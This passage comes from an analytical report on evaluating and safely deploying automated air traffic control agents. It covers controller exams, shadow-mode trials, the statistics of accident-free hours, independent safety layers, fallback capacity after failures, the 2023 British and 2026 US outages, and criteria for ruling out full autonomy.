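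Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed by enough to affect two other sectors. Its developers then changed the rules so that Hawk gave exit levels more priority, identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level.

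The written comments made this progress possible. The developers would have learned much less from a low coordination score than from a description of which aircraft missed its level and what a controller would have done about it.

The exam also showed that one agent was too slow to keep up in real time, according to NATS's lead researcher Richard Cannon in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*. A simulation that pauses for each decision can hide this problem. The developers had to limit how far ahead the agent planned, and it then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power, not the agent's logic. He may be right, but an operational system also has to keep up in real time.

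Instructors' grades are only useful if the instructors broadly agree. To test this, at least seven instructors independently graded 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough agreement to tell strong performances from weak ones, but a borderline grade could depend on who gave it. Instructors agreed about as much on agents as on trainees.

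Passing the exam would still be only modest evidence that an agent is ready for live traffic. The exam covers 90 minutes of traffic in exercises written for beginners, and humans who pass go on to more advanced training. An examiner can also assume that a trainee who handles three exercises well understands enough to react sensibly to something new, but cannot assume this of a set of rules. The exam is therefore more useful for identifying agents that are not ready than for confirming that an agent is ready. Hawk runs on hand-written rules, so its grades are also a poor guide to what newer kinds of AI could achieve.

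### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Both agents failed on safety, although neither had a loss of separation. The assessor noted that Falcon often did not ensure separation. For Hawk, the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk later corrected with new headings.

Controllers ensure separation when they give clearances that would keep aircraft apart even without further instructions. Suppose one airliner is cruising at 30,000 feet while another climbs through 24,000 feet towards 34,000, and the two will come within 5 miles of each other in four minutes. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be at 32,000 feet by then, safely above the first. An agent that relies on this prediction would clear it straight to 34,000 feet, and the two aircraft would usually stay separated.

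But a heavy aircraft might climb at only 1,400 feet a minute. After four minutes it would be at 29,600 feet, just 400 feet below the other airliner. A controller who was watching could notice the slow climb and turn one of the aircraft, if the radio worked. The fail-safe choice is to clear the climbing aircraft only to 29,000 feet at first, and let it climb further once the two have passed. It then stays at least 1,000 feet below the other airliner however slowly it climbs, though it may have to fly level for a few minutes.

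Both agents would have received full marks on a test that counted only losses of separation. The difference between avoiding a loss of separation and ensuring separation matters even more for automation than for people, because traffic with ensured separation stays safe for a while if the software stops working. Mallard's check for 15 minutes of radio failure is a version of the same principle that a computer can test, but Mallard has not yet been assessed in the exam.

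### Replaying recorded traffic

Recorded traffic contains awkward combinations of weather, delays and pilot requests that someone writing an exercise might never think of. Karp and Iannotta, in *Aerospace America*, describe an early trial in which a Bluebird agent controlled recorded traffic in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet. Human controllers handled recorded traffic in the sector above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures. Controllers' comments also helped the developers correct the digital twin, for instance where aircraft entered a sector unrealistically.

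By replaying recorded traffic, a provider can test two versions of an agent on the same day's traffic, or choose the fifty worst thunderstorm days of the past decade. It can also compare the agent's choices with those of the controllers who were on duty. It should keep some days hidden from the developers, who may otherwise gradually tune the agent to traffic it has already been tested on.

Recorded traffic stops being a reliable guide once the agent acts differently from the original controller. In Bluebird's digital twin, an aircraft becomes simulated when the agent's sector takes control of it, while aircraft outside that sector keep following their recorded paths. If the agent delivers a flight to the next sector three minutes earlier than the real controller did, the flight may conflict with a recorded aircraft. The test would then report a conflict that a person would have prevented,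 because no controller is there to move either aircraft. Simulating the neighbouring sectors as well would solve this, but less of the test would then come from real events.

### Shadow mode and its missing consequences

In shadow mode, software runs on live data and its decisions are recorded but never sent to aircraft. Bluebird planned such a trial for 2026. A one-way link would carry live flight data out of NATS's Swanwick centre, an agent would give instructions to digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty.

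The trial may not have happened. At the start of 2026, Keane and colleagues still described it as an aim. They had recently gained access to live data, but were still developing the twin's ability to use it. A NATS statement in March 2026 about two awards for the project did not mention a live trial. The partners do not appear to have published any results by early December, although Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* had reported that the project would end in 2026. NATS (2026) did announce in January that a platform derived from Bluebird had helped to assess human trainee controllers the previous autumn.

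Even a successful shadow trial would have a basic flaw, because real aircraft obey the human controller. Suppose that at 10:00 the agent decides to turn a flight left, but the controller tells the pilot to climb. The flight climbs, so by 10:05 the traffic differs from what the left turn would have produced, and nobody can observe how that turn would have worked out.

The researchers could keep giving the agent the real positions of all aircraft. It would then make every decision in traffic that a competent controller had just sorted out. Its own mistakes would never build up, so an agent that slowly let aircraft bunch together could look excellent. The researchers could instead simulate the results of the agent's decisions, as Bluebird plans to do. Mistakes could then build up, but the simulation has errors of its own. If the twin's average airspeed error of 16.8 knots lasted for ten minutes,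 an aircraft would end up about 3 miles from its predicted position, more than half the separation minimum.

When the agent and the controller independently choose the same clearance, the real flight shows what that clearance led to, which partly avoids this problem. But these are likely to be the easier cases. When the two disagree, a panel of controllers could judge both choices without knowing which came from the software. A simple rate of agreement would mean little, since good controllers often disagree with each other too.

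Shadow mode is much better at testing whether an agent can cope with live data. Keane and colleagues want the twin to monitor whether data arrive late and whether traffic has moved outside the conditions it was built for, and to warn agents when its predictions become unreliable. Live data also contain errors that researchers have already removed from historical records, such as two flights with the same call sign. The agent has to work from a weather forecast, because the more accurate reconstruction of the day's winds does not exist yet. A few months of shadow running would show how often these problems arise and whether the software detects them.

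### Supervised advice in one sector

The next step is to let the software influence real flights, with a controller deciding on each clearance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a future scenario in which an agent that has passed the basic exam recommends clearances in one London sector. The controller would accept, change or reject each one and speak to pilots as usual. A safety officer would watch, and the system would record every recommendation and response. The agent would not learn during the trial, so all the evidence would apply to one fixed version.

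A trial like this would be the first chance to see what happens when real aircraft follow the agent's choices. It would also show whether recommendations arrive in time and translate easily into standard radio phrases. But controllers would block the worst recommendations, which matter most for delegated automation, so the consequences of those recommendations would again have to be simulated. Reviewers should therefore assess every recommendation, including the rejected ones.

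Controllers may also start to accept poor advice, as people did in the experiments on reliance, so in some sessions they could enter their own choice before seeing the agent's. This takes extra time, so the trial should begin with light traffic. A high acceptance rate would then be evidence that the agent helps a controller in that sector. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent could work there without a controller, or in a busier sector with more climbing and descending traffic.

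### How many accident-free hours would be enough

No test in this sequence can show directly that an automated controller is safe enough, because accidents are too rare. Suppose accidents happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* flight hours is e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the accident rate = 3 ÷ flight hours without an accident

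ESARR 4, a safety requirement that Eurocontrol adopted in 2001, sets a commonly used European target of at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, counting only accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated controller meets this target would take about 194 million flight hours without such an accident (3 divided by the target rate). A sector that averages 20 aircraft around the clock produces about 175,000 flight hours a year, so it would need about 1,100 years.

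| Evidence from one sector with 20 aircraft | Flight hours | Highest accident rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-minute exam | 30 | 1 in 10 hours |
| One year of continuous operation | 175,000 | 1 in 58,000 hours |
| Ten years of continuous operation | 1.75 million | 1 in 584,000 hours |
| 1,100 years of continuous operation | 194 million | 1 in 65 million hours |

The requirement for one automated function is even stricter, because the target covers all of air traffic management and a single function should use up only part of it. If that part were a tenth, the sector would need 11,000 years to accumulate enough hours. A single accident, even one caused by bad luck, would raise the number of hours needed by more than half. A major software update would make the earlier hours less relevant. Since requirements change, a provider should confirm which target its regulator currently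 applies.

At 50 times real speed, 100 computers could simulate 1,100 years of traffic in one sector in under three months, but the result would apply only to dangers that the simulation includes. If it left out a failure that causes an accident once in 10 million flight hours, the real accident rate would be at least six times the target. However long it ran, the simulation would not reveal this failure.

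The same rule is more useful for events that a trial can observe in large numbers. Suppose an agent makes three recommendations per flight, for 40 flights an hour, 12 hours a day, over 180 days. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in those 259,200 recommendations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 86,000 is dangerous in similar traffic. This holds only if the reviewers would recognise a dangerous recommendation when they saw one.

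### Learning from events short of an accident

Precursors are events that can lead to an accident, such as losses of separation, late clearances and failures to ensure separation. They happen far more often than accidents, so a provider can measure them. Hawk's exam is an extreme example, with six failures to ensure separation but no loss of separation in 90 minutes.

To estimate an accident rate from precursors, an analyst multiplies how often they happen by the chance that one ends in an accident. Suppose a sector has one loss of separation per 50,000 flight hours, and 1 in 10,000 of these ends in a collision. The accident rate is then one per 500 million flight hours, well within the target.

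The second number is a problem because it comes from experience with human controllers. People often notice a loss of separation as it develops and act to limit it, whereas software that has failed to detect a conflict may do nothing. If 1 in 1,000 of the software's losses of separation ended in a collision, the collision rate would be 1 in 50 million, over the target, even though losses were no more frequent than before. An analyst should therefore count the events and also look at how close the aircraft came and who or what moved them apart.

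### What a proof can cover

A formal proof shows that software meets a stated requirement for every input that satisfies stated assumptions. It is a powerful way to deal with rare cases because testers don't have to wait for them to happen.

Mallard's lanes, for example, have centrelines 7 miles apart. If each aircraft stays within 1 mile of its own centreline, aircraft in different lanes will always be at least 5 miles apart. But the navigation standard that Kent and colleagues rely on requires aircraft to stay within 1 mile for only 95% of flight time. The 5-mile result does not cover the remaining time, though wider lanes or a monitor for straying aircraft could.

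A provider could also prove that a program never issues a clearance that fails a given safety check. This is easier for a small, separate checker than for a large planning system, and the proof would still hold when the planner changed. It would not show that the check is right or that the radar data are accurate. Pepper and colleagues argue that formal methods are not enough on their own because they cannot capture controllers' judgement of a situation. For example, it is hard to write a requirement that a plan should not create problems for the controller in the next sector, so examination by controllers can complement a proof.

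### Adding independent safety layers

Separate systems can also catch the software's mistakes. A short-term conflict alert runs on the ground, and airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close.

Independent layers can reduce the testing that each one needs. Suppose an automated controller creates a dangerous situation once every 100,000 flight hours, and a safety layer fails to resolve 1 in 1,000 such situations. If the failures are independent, an accident happens once every 100 million hours, which meets the target. A provider can test each of these failure rates far more easily than the combined rate.

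A weakness shared by the automated controller and the safety layer undoes much of the gain from having both, as it does with a controller and a conflict probe. If 1% of the dangerous situations arise from faulty data that also disable the safety layer, the accident rate rises to about 1 in 9 million hours, seven times the target. Such faults are realistic, since an aircraft that transmits the wrong height can mislead the automated controller, the conflict alert and another aircraft's collision-avoidance system at the same time.

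A test can miss an error if it relies on the same simulator as the system being tested. Mallard checks its plans in BluebirdDT, a digital twin, and its developers use the same twin to test Mallard. If simulated aircraft climb faster than real ones, Mallard may approve an unsafe plan and the test may then pass it. A checker built by a different team, with another model of aircraft performance and its own source of position data, would be more likely to find the error.

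## Handing traffic back to people when automation fails

An automated controller will fail one day, however well a provider tests it, and people will have to control the traffic it was handling. Before letting automation raise traffic, a provider should measure fallback capacity, the amount of traffic people could safely handle after a failure, because airlines soon build their schedules around any extra capacity. Controllers also lose practice when they leave routine traffic to software, which reduces fallback capacity as traffic grows.

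### Estimating fallback capacity

Task times give a starting point. In the earlier example, a sector with 56 seconds of controller time for each flight could take 45 flights an hour. The number of aircraft in the sector at any moment also depends on how long each one stays:

aircraft in the sector = flights per hour × hours each flight spends there

If each flight takes 20 minutes to cross, the sector holds 15 aircraft on average. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* treated an average of more than 15 aircraft as high-density traffic in its simulated sector, so 15 is a reasonable example.

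However, this is the capacity of controllers who have followed the traffic all along. Controllers who take over after a failure start without a clear picture of the traffic, possibly without their conflict probe, and with aircraft on routes that no controller chose. A provider therefore needs to switch off the automation without warning in simulator runs at several traffic levels, and find the highest level at which controllers recover without a loss of separation. By the rule used earlier for accident-free hours, 60 successful runs at one level would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 would take 300 successful runs. The result also applies only to the staffing tested, so a sector with one controller at night needs separate tests.

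### From the first fault to a stable sector

Suppose controllers can manage 15 aircraft in a sector, but an automated system is managing 30 there when the software fails. Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, divide recovery into detecting the problem, diagnosing it and correcting it. They advise comparing the time recovery takes with how fast the danger develops.

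A failure is easy to detect when the software stops completely, but much harder when it keeps running with bad data. Shorrock and Straeter expected corrupt, spurious or late data to make up a growing share of failures as hardware improved and software spread. They also cite an experiment in which people were 60% less likely to detect a failure when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied.

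When automation fails, an alarm should tell the controller what has stopped, but alarms can fail too. A system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers failed during a US network outage in 2009, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

Next, the controller has to rebuild a picture of where each aircraft is, where it is going and which clearance the software last sent it. They must deal with the nearest conflicts before that picture is complete. One controller told Shorrock and Straeter that when a conflict coincides with a technical failure, it is easy to neglect routine traffic.

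Somebody must also ask neighbouring sectors to stop sending aircraft, which can be difficult. When one European centre lost sixty communication lines for six to eight hours, its controllers did not have the airports' phone numbers to hand because they had always used speed dial, so supervisors had to give them out. Finally, the controller moves surplus aircraft into other sectors until 15 remain.

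### Which traffic levels are recoverable

Moving 15 surplus aircraft at 20 seconds each takes 5 minutes. Suppose two of the 30 aircraft are 40 nautical miles apart at the same level, flying directly towards each other at 450 knots each. They close at 15 miles a minute, so they reach the 5-mile minimum separation in 2 minutes 20 seconds. The software may have planned to turn one of them a minute later, but it failed before sending the clearance.

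The controller therefore has to find and separate this pair while the sector is still overloaded. Assume 20 seconds to notice and understand the alarm, 3 seconds to check each aircraft, 10 seconds to give an instruction, and 45 seconds for the pilot to respond and climb 1,000 feet. If the controller checks the dangerous pair last, this takes 2 minutes with 15 aircraft, leaving 20 seconds to spare. With 30 aircraft it takes 2 minutes 45 seconds, which is 25 seconds too long. The limit is 21 aircraft, or 11 if the alarm comes 30 seconds late. A short-term conflict alert could identify the pair much sooner, if it still works.

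Clearing the surplus sets another limit:

highest recoverable traffic = fallback capacity + (safe time − takeover time) ÷ time to move one aircraft

Safe time is how long the traffic stays separated without new instructions. Takeover time runs from the failure until the controller is ready to move aircraft. The times in the table are assumptions, except for the 2 minutes 20 seconds calculated for the head-on pair.

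| Fallback capacity | Safe time | Takeover time | Time to move one aircraft | Highest recoverable traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 min 20 s | None | 20 s | 22 |
| 15 | 2 min 20 s | 1 min | 20 s | 19 |
| 15 | 2 min 20 s | 1 min | 40 s | 17 |
| 15 | 2 min 20 s | 2 min | 20 s | 16 |
| 15 | 6 min | 1 min | 20 s | 30 |
| 15 | 6 min | 2 min | 40 s | 21 |
| 12 | 6 min | 1 min | 20 s | 27 |

Thirty aircraft are recoverable in only one of these cases, and it requires traffic that stays safe for six minutes by itself.

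The formula assumes that aircraft enter the sector at the same rate as they normally leave it. With 30 aircraft that each stay 20 minutes, this is 1.5 a minute in each direction. If the inflow stopped at once, the surplus would fall by 4.5 aircraft a minute instead of 3, and clearing it would take 3 minutes 20 seconds instead of 5, but flights just outside the boundary have nowhere else to go. The formula also assumes that neighbouring sectors have room. If the same failure hits a whole centre, every sector in it may need to offload aircraft at the same time.

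### How assumed takeover times compare with real ones

A takeover time of one minute is probably optimistic. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students were 12.1 seconds slower to respond with more automation, even though they usually had only eight aircraft in the sector and the software went on resolving other conflicts. Among students whose software only highlighted pairs of aircraft, each one-point rise in workload above their own average added 5.76 seconds to their response. Suddenly receiving 30 aircraft would sharply increase a controller's workload, though results from students may not apply to controllers. The experiment measured responses to single missed conflicts, so it gives little indication of how long a full takeover would last.

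Real outages provide some evidence of how controllers cope when radio and radar fail. On 28 April 2025, controllers handling Newark's arrivals and departures lost both with about 15 to 20 flights under their control. CNN's *Inside the multi-day meltdown at Newark airport* reports about 30 seconds of silence, during which one crew called five times before getting an answer. A controller told another crew to stay on its arrival route and hold 6,000 feet. No aircraft collided, but at least five FAA employees then took 45 days of trauma leave. These controllers had been directing the traffic themselves until the failure, so they had a better starting point than someone supervising software. The leave shows that a short failure can reduce staffing, and therefore fallback capacity, for weeks.

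Stopping the inflow can take even longer. In the US outage of November 2026, 18 minutes passed between the first trouble and the order to halt departures. At 1.5 aircraft a minute, 27 more would enter the example sector in that time. A neighbouring controller could respond to a phone call much faster than a national authority can stop all departures, but it is unrealistic to plan for the inflow to stop immediately.

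### The British flight-planning failure of August 2023

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, NATS's flight plan processing system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. About 20 seconds later, both the primary system and its backup had stopped. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how they failed.

The software had to find the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints to the plan, as it normally does, and the software accepted an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original version. It rejected two candidates and then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight appeared to leave Britain before entering it, so the primary system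 shut down to avoid passing what looked like bad data to controllers. The backup received the same plan, ran the same software and shut down too.

Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour. The plan that had triggered the failure stayed at the front of the queue, so the system failed again each time engineers reconnected it.

| Local time | Event |
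|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop |
| 10:43 | NATS tells Eurocontrol that it needs flight restrictions |
| 11:00 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect across British airspace |
| 12:39 | Engineers bring in the software's supplier |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. The review found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from it. Controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data, staff concentrated on updating the plans of airborne flights, and the restrictions limited traffic to what those staff could manage. In practice the stored data provided less than four hours, because flights change speed, route and height. NATS estimated that it would need restrictions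 after about two hours in any case.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. But according to an addendum to the review, the original 2018 software had a check that would have sent the problem plan to a person while the system processed the rest. The supplier left this check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, and NATS did not know the check had existed. A long record of success can therefore mislead if it spans a major update.

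### The US telecommunications failure of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. The technician did not know about the fault and forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line across the network.

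Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overloaded older equipment and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) reports that the trouble began at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time. The FAA halted departures nationwide at about 3:54 and allowed them again at 8:15. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the outage.

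Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, so controllers could still guide flights to their destinations, and the ground stop kept more from taking off. In *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*, Chokshi lists other ways to reach a crew, including emergency frequencies, text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from a tower. These help an aircraft land safely, but most are too slow for keeping aircraft separated minute by minute in a busy sector.

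The cause is still disputed. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames how L3Harris configured and placed the new one. According to The Wall Street Journal, a report by Cisco, which makes the routers that became overloaded, also criticises the placement and says that L3Harris's slow detection prolonged the outage. On 2 December, Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that the maker of SMART denied any link between the outage and its planning tool. The findings so far concern only the network.

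At the Senate hearing that day, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had caused so much trouble when 68 earlier ones had not, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. Bedford's account suggests that the new router was connected to a faulty line, unlike the earlier ones. As in Britain, the many earlier successes had not tested the combination of conditions that caused the failure.

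Neither outage tested a takeover from automation, because human controllers were already separating the aircraft. They could cope partly because each sector had only as much traffic as people normally handle. If automation had doubled that traffic, a ground stop would not have removed the excess aircraft already in the air.

### When a backup shares the primary's fault

Suppose a primary system fails once a year and its backup is unavailable 1 time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they are down together about once in 1,000 years. But if 5% of the primary's failures also stop the backup, both fail about once in 20 years. Making the backup itself more reliable would barely change that figure, because nearly all the joint failures have a common cause.

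The two British systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against a fire or a broken machine. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware and received the same flight plan. A backup like this will repeat any failure caused by the software's logic.

Other backups share a network or a route with the primary system. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that in November 2026 messages flooded a network that carried both primary and backup lines, leaving controllers with intermittent signals on both. In Dallas in September 2025, cuts to two fibre-optic cables disabled the primary and secondary data paths, according to an American Airlines executive quoted in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said that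 L3Harris had failed to ensure that the backups worked.

Maintenance can also connect two otherwise separate systems. In January 2023, the FAA stopped domestic departures after losing the system that sends pilots notices about hazards. The Hill's *FAA finds outage was unintentionally caused by contractors* reports that contractors had deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with its backup. Synchronising keeps the backup current, but it can also copy mistakes into it.

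A backup can also be broken long before anyone needs it. Demirjian reports in *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system* that when a circuit failed at a US facility in September 2026, staff discovered that a construction crew had already cut 600 feet of the backup fibre. Regular tests reduce this danger. If a backup breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average, it will be out of action about 5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests.

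### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to cap traffic at fallback capacity. With no surplus aircraft to move, the controller can concentrate on the nearest conflicts. The provider gives up most of the extra capacity, but it can still gain shorter routes, lighter workloads and fewer hours of routine work. The controller would still need to take over quickly, because the head-on pair would be just as dangerous in a sector with 15 aircraft.

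Providers could instead raise fallback capacity by employing more people, but NATS estimated that doing 80% of its flight-plan processing by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. The 2023 failure cost about seven to nine times that annual amount. The review panel accepted that the expense was not justified, partly because so much manual entry would introduce errors. For tactical control, the calculation must also include the risk of a collision, and extra staff help only to the extent that they can divide the traffic between them.

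A second system with different software, and preferably different data, can take over when the first one fails. It only has to keep aircraft apart while people reduce the traffic, so it need not find efficient routes. NATS already uses different software in its backup radio and radar systems, but neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any provider that did so for flight plans. The main objection is the cost of developing, integrating and approving two systems. In this case, a second system might well have worked, because the supplier's programmers had missed a requirement in NATS's specification that the software cope with duplicate waypoint names. A separate team could have met that requirement, though it would have repeated any mistake in the specification itself.

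The software can also give people more time by keeping every aircraft on a path that stays free of conflicts for several minutes without further instructions. To guarantee six minutes, it would have to resolve a conflict between aircraft closing head-on at 900 knots while they were still 95 miles apart. Pilots must already have the necessary clearances, because a turn the software plans to send in four minutes will never be sent if the software fails in three. Acting this early makes some flights turn or level off unnecessarily, since predictions are less certain further ahead. The guarantee must also cover aircraft about to enter the sector. If a sector's planned traffic cannot stay free of conflicts for long enough, people are not a real fallback there, which matters when deciding whether to allow full autonomy.

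I would start with the cap and raise it only as far as the other measures have been shown to work in unannounced failures. A busy sector probably needs both a second system and a longer safe time. Without a second system, controllers have to take over after every software failure, and even with one, a few seconds' delay in switching to it could be dangerous if the safe time is too short.

Regular manual practice supports all of these measures by maintaining fallback capacity. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates a controller's vigilance from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation accordingly. Even if the system works well, an alert controller can still be out of practice.

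Controllers should practise the whole takeover, with an unexpected failure, full traffic and real phone calls to neighbouring sectors. The British review recommended regular rehearsals of major incidents across the aviation industry, and airports and airlines need to take part because they have to hold flights on the ground. The provider can use the same exercises to update its estimate of fallback capacity. If controllers who once managed 15 aircraft can now manage only 12, the provider should lower the traffic limit until they recover their skills.

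## Deciding when full autonomy is ruled out

When a sector holds 30 aircraft and people can manage only 15, the supervisor cannot take over if the software fails. The software is then separating the traffic by itself, even if the supervisor is formally responsible. A provider should therefore decide in advance, for each function, whether it would accept full autonomy. If not, it should limit traffic to a level that people can manage themselves.

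In the 1990s, the FAA asked for advice on the limits of automation. In response, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) proposed a limit that is still a good starting point.

### The limit of 1998

The panel recommended high levels of automation for tasks with "relatively little uncertainty and risk". For tasks with more of either, it wrote that automated decision-making "should not proceed beyond the level of suggesting a preferred decision/action alternative", which is step 4 on its ten-step scale. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion once a person approves, at step 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at step 10 the computer ignores the person. The panel also wanted controllers to carry out a single recommended action by hand or voice, to encourage them to review it. Level 2 of the European Master Plan, at which software sends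 the approved clearance, goes slightly beyond that advice.

A design could exceed the limit only if it prevented the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork. It also had to counteract complacency, let people recover from failures, and provide a way to resolve a conflict after separation was lost. Whoever wanted more automation had to prove that the design met these conditions.

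The National Research Council explained the difference in risk by comparing two decisions. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has easily predictable results. The result of issuing a clearance is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

The panel also doubted that testing could show software to be reliable. If a physical device works under two similar loads, engineers can usually assume that it works under the loads between them, but they cannot assume this of software. The panel's example was an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994. Its autopilot was levelling off by following a table of climb rates fixed when that mode began. During a simulated engine failure, the software carried on as though both engines had full power, and the aircraft pitched up, lost speed and went out of control. Other failures are hard to imagine in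 advance, such as the power cut at New York's terminal control facility caused by a construction worker with a digger.

Finally, the panel argued that safety depends on how much more time controllers have than they need to recover. A radar failure is therefore much worse at the evening peak than at three in the morning. The panel warned against using median response times to judge this margin. If traffic stays safe for 140 seconds and half of the controllers recover within 60, a plan based on the median appears to leave 80 seconds to spare, but the slowest controllers, who need 150 seconds, would recover 10 seconds too late.

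### Later evidence on the panel's limit

Experiments since 1998 partly support the panel. Griffiths and colleagues found that recovery was slower with more automation, but the highlighting experiment by Bowden and colleagues weakens the idea that people stay alert when automation only advises them. The panel had recommended high automation of information, so a programme can follow the panel's recommendations closely and still have controllers who overlook what the software misses.

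The panel's way of sorting tasks has another weakness. The step that stopped NATS's flight-planning system in August 2023, finding where a flight plan leaves British airspace, looks like a predictable, low-risk decision. A provider should therefore consider what happens if the whole function stops, as well as if one decision is wrong.

The distinction between handovers and clearances has held up better, because the uncertainty comes from pilots, aircraft and weather. Better software cannot remove that uncertainty, but it can choose fail-safe clearances that allow for it. The risk in a task therefore depends partly on how the software does it, so a fixed list of tasks too risky to automate would eventually go out of date. The panel's judgement that learning systems were not ready for operational use applied to the technology of 1998 and is little guide to today's.

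### Five questions for each function

In a more durable test, the provider first states the function, its operating envelope and the highest traffic planned. The provider then asks five questions, and one bad answer rules out full autonomy however good the others are, since even a very reliable program cannot separate aircraft it cannot detect.

| Full autonomy is ruled out if | Is this permanent? | Evidence that could lift it |
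|---|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce the operating envelope | Yes, in airspace that must stay open to aircraft that cannot or will not cooperate. Otherwise no | Records showing that the software detects every excluded aircraft or event and keeps traffic safe until that aircraft has left |
| The traffic cannot survive a failure at the planned level | No. It depends on traffic and on the backup | Unannounced failures at peak traffic, with a second system keeping aircraft apart and no help from people |
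| The primary system and its backup can fail together | No for software, power and networks. Partly, for data that only the aircraft can supply | Separate teams, specifications and data sources, and tests that feed the same faulty input to both systems |
| Nobody can lawfully answer for the decisions | No | A law or approval that names the responsible organisation, with insurance and records to support it |
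| The provider cannot show the required reliability | No, but it may last for decades | Measured failure rates for independent safety layers, proofs of narrow properties, and long service at lower levels of automation |

Answering the questions about the envelope and the law first saves money, because a provider can often do so from documents, while evidence of reliability takes years to collect and cannot come from accident-free hours alone.

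A failure is harder to survive under full autonomy than under supervision, because the plan cannot rely on a person taking over in time. An airliner also has to keep flying until it lands, so it cannot simply stop as a driverless car can at the roadside. If 30 aircraft each take 20 minutes to cross a sector, a backup must keep them apart for up to 20 minutes, even if no more enter, and the next sectors must be able to accept them.

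If people cannot take over at the planned traffic level either, the provider has to rule out delegated automation there too.

### Traffic outside the envelope

Emergencies will still occur within an operating envelope that is meant to exclude them. If one flight in 10,000 had an emergency, a sector that handles 45 flights an hour for 16 hours a day would have about 26 emergencies a year, and a sector that handles 8 flights an hour for five hours a night would have one or two.

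Some emergencies develop too quickly for the software to hand them over to a person. An aircraft that loses cabin pressure at 36,000 feet may descend to 10,000 feet at 6,000 feet a minute. It gets there in 4 minutes 20 seconds and crosses every level in between, so the software must start moving other aircraft at once. The provider must therefore test the software on emergencies, even if a person normally deals with them.

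Aircraft without data link are easier to exclude, because the provider can check their equipment before they enter. But an equipped aircraft can lose its link in flight. It then needs a clearance that remains safe without further messages, or software that can also speak and understand speech on the radio.

Military aircraft raise a legal problem as well as a technical one. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, applies to civil aircraft, so a civil regulator cannot simply impose its equipment rules on air forces, though it can often agree with them on separate airspace. An aircraft that transmits nothing may appear only on primary radar, which ordinarily gives its position but not its height. If such aircraft have a right to use the airspace, or can easily stray into it, this condition rules out full autonomy until sensors can track them well enough.

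Height data also limit how independent a backup can be, because even two very different ground systems may both rely on the height an aircraft reports. Ground stations that measure height independently would help, but only where they have coverage.

### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

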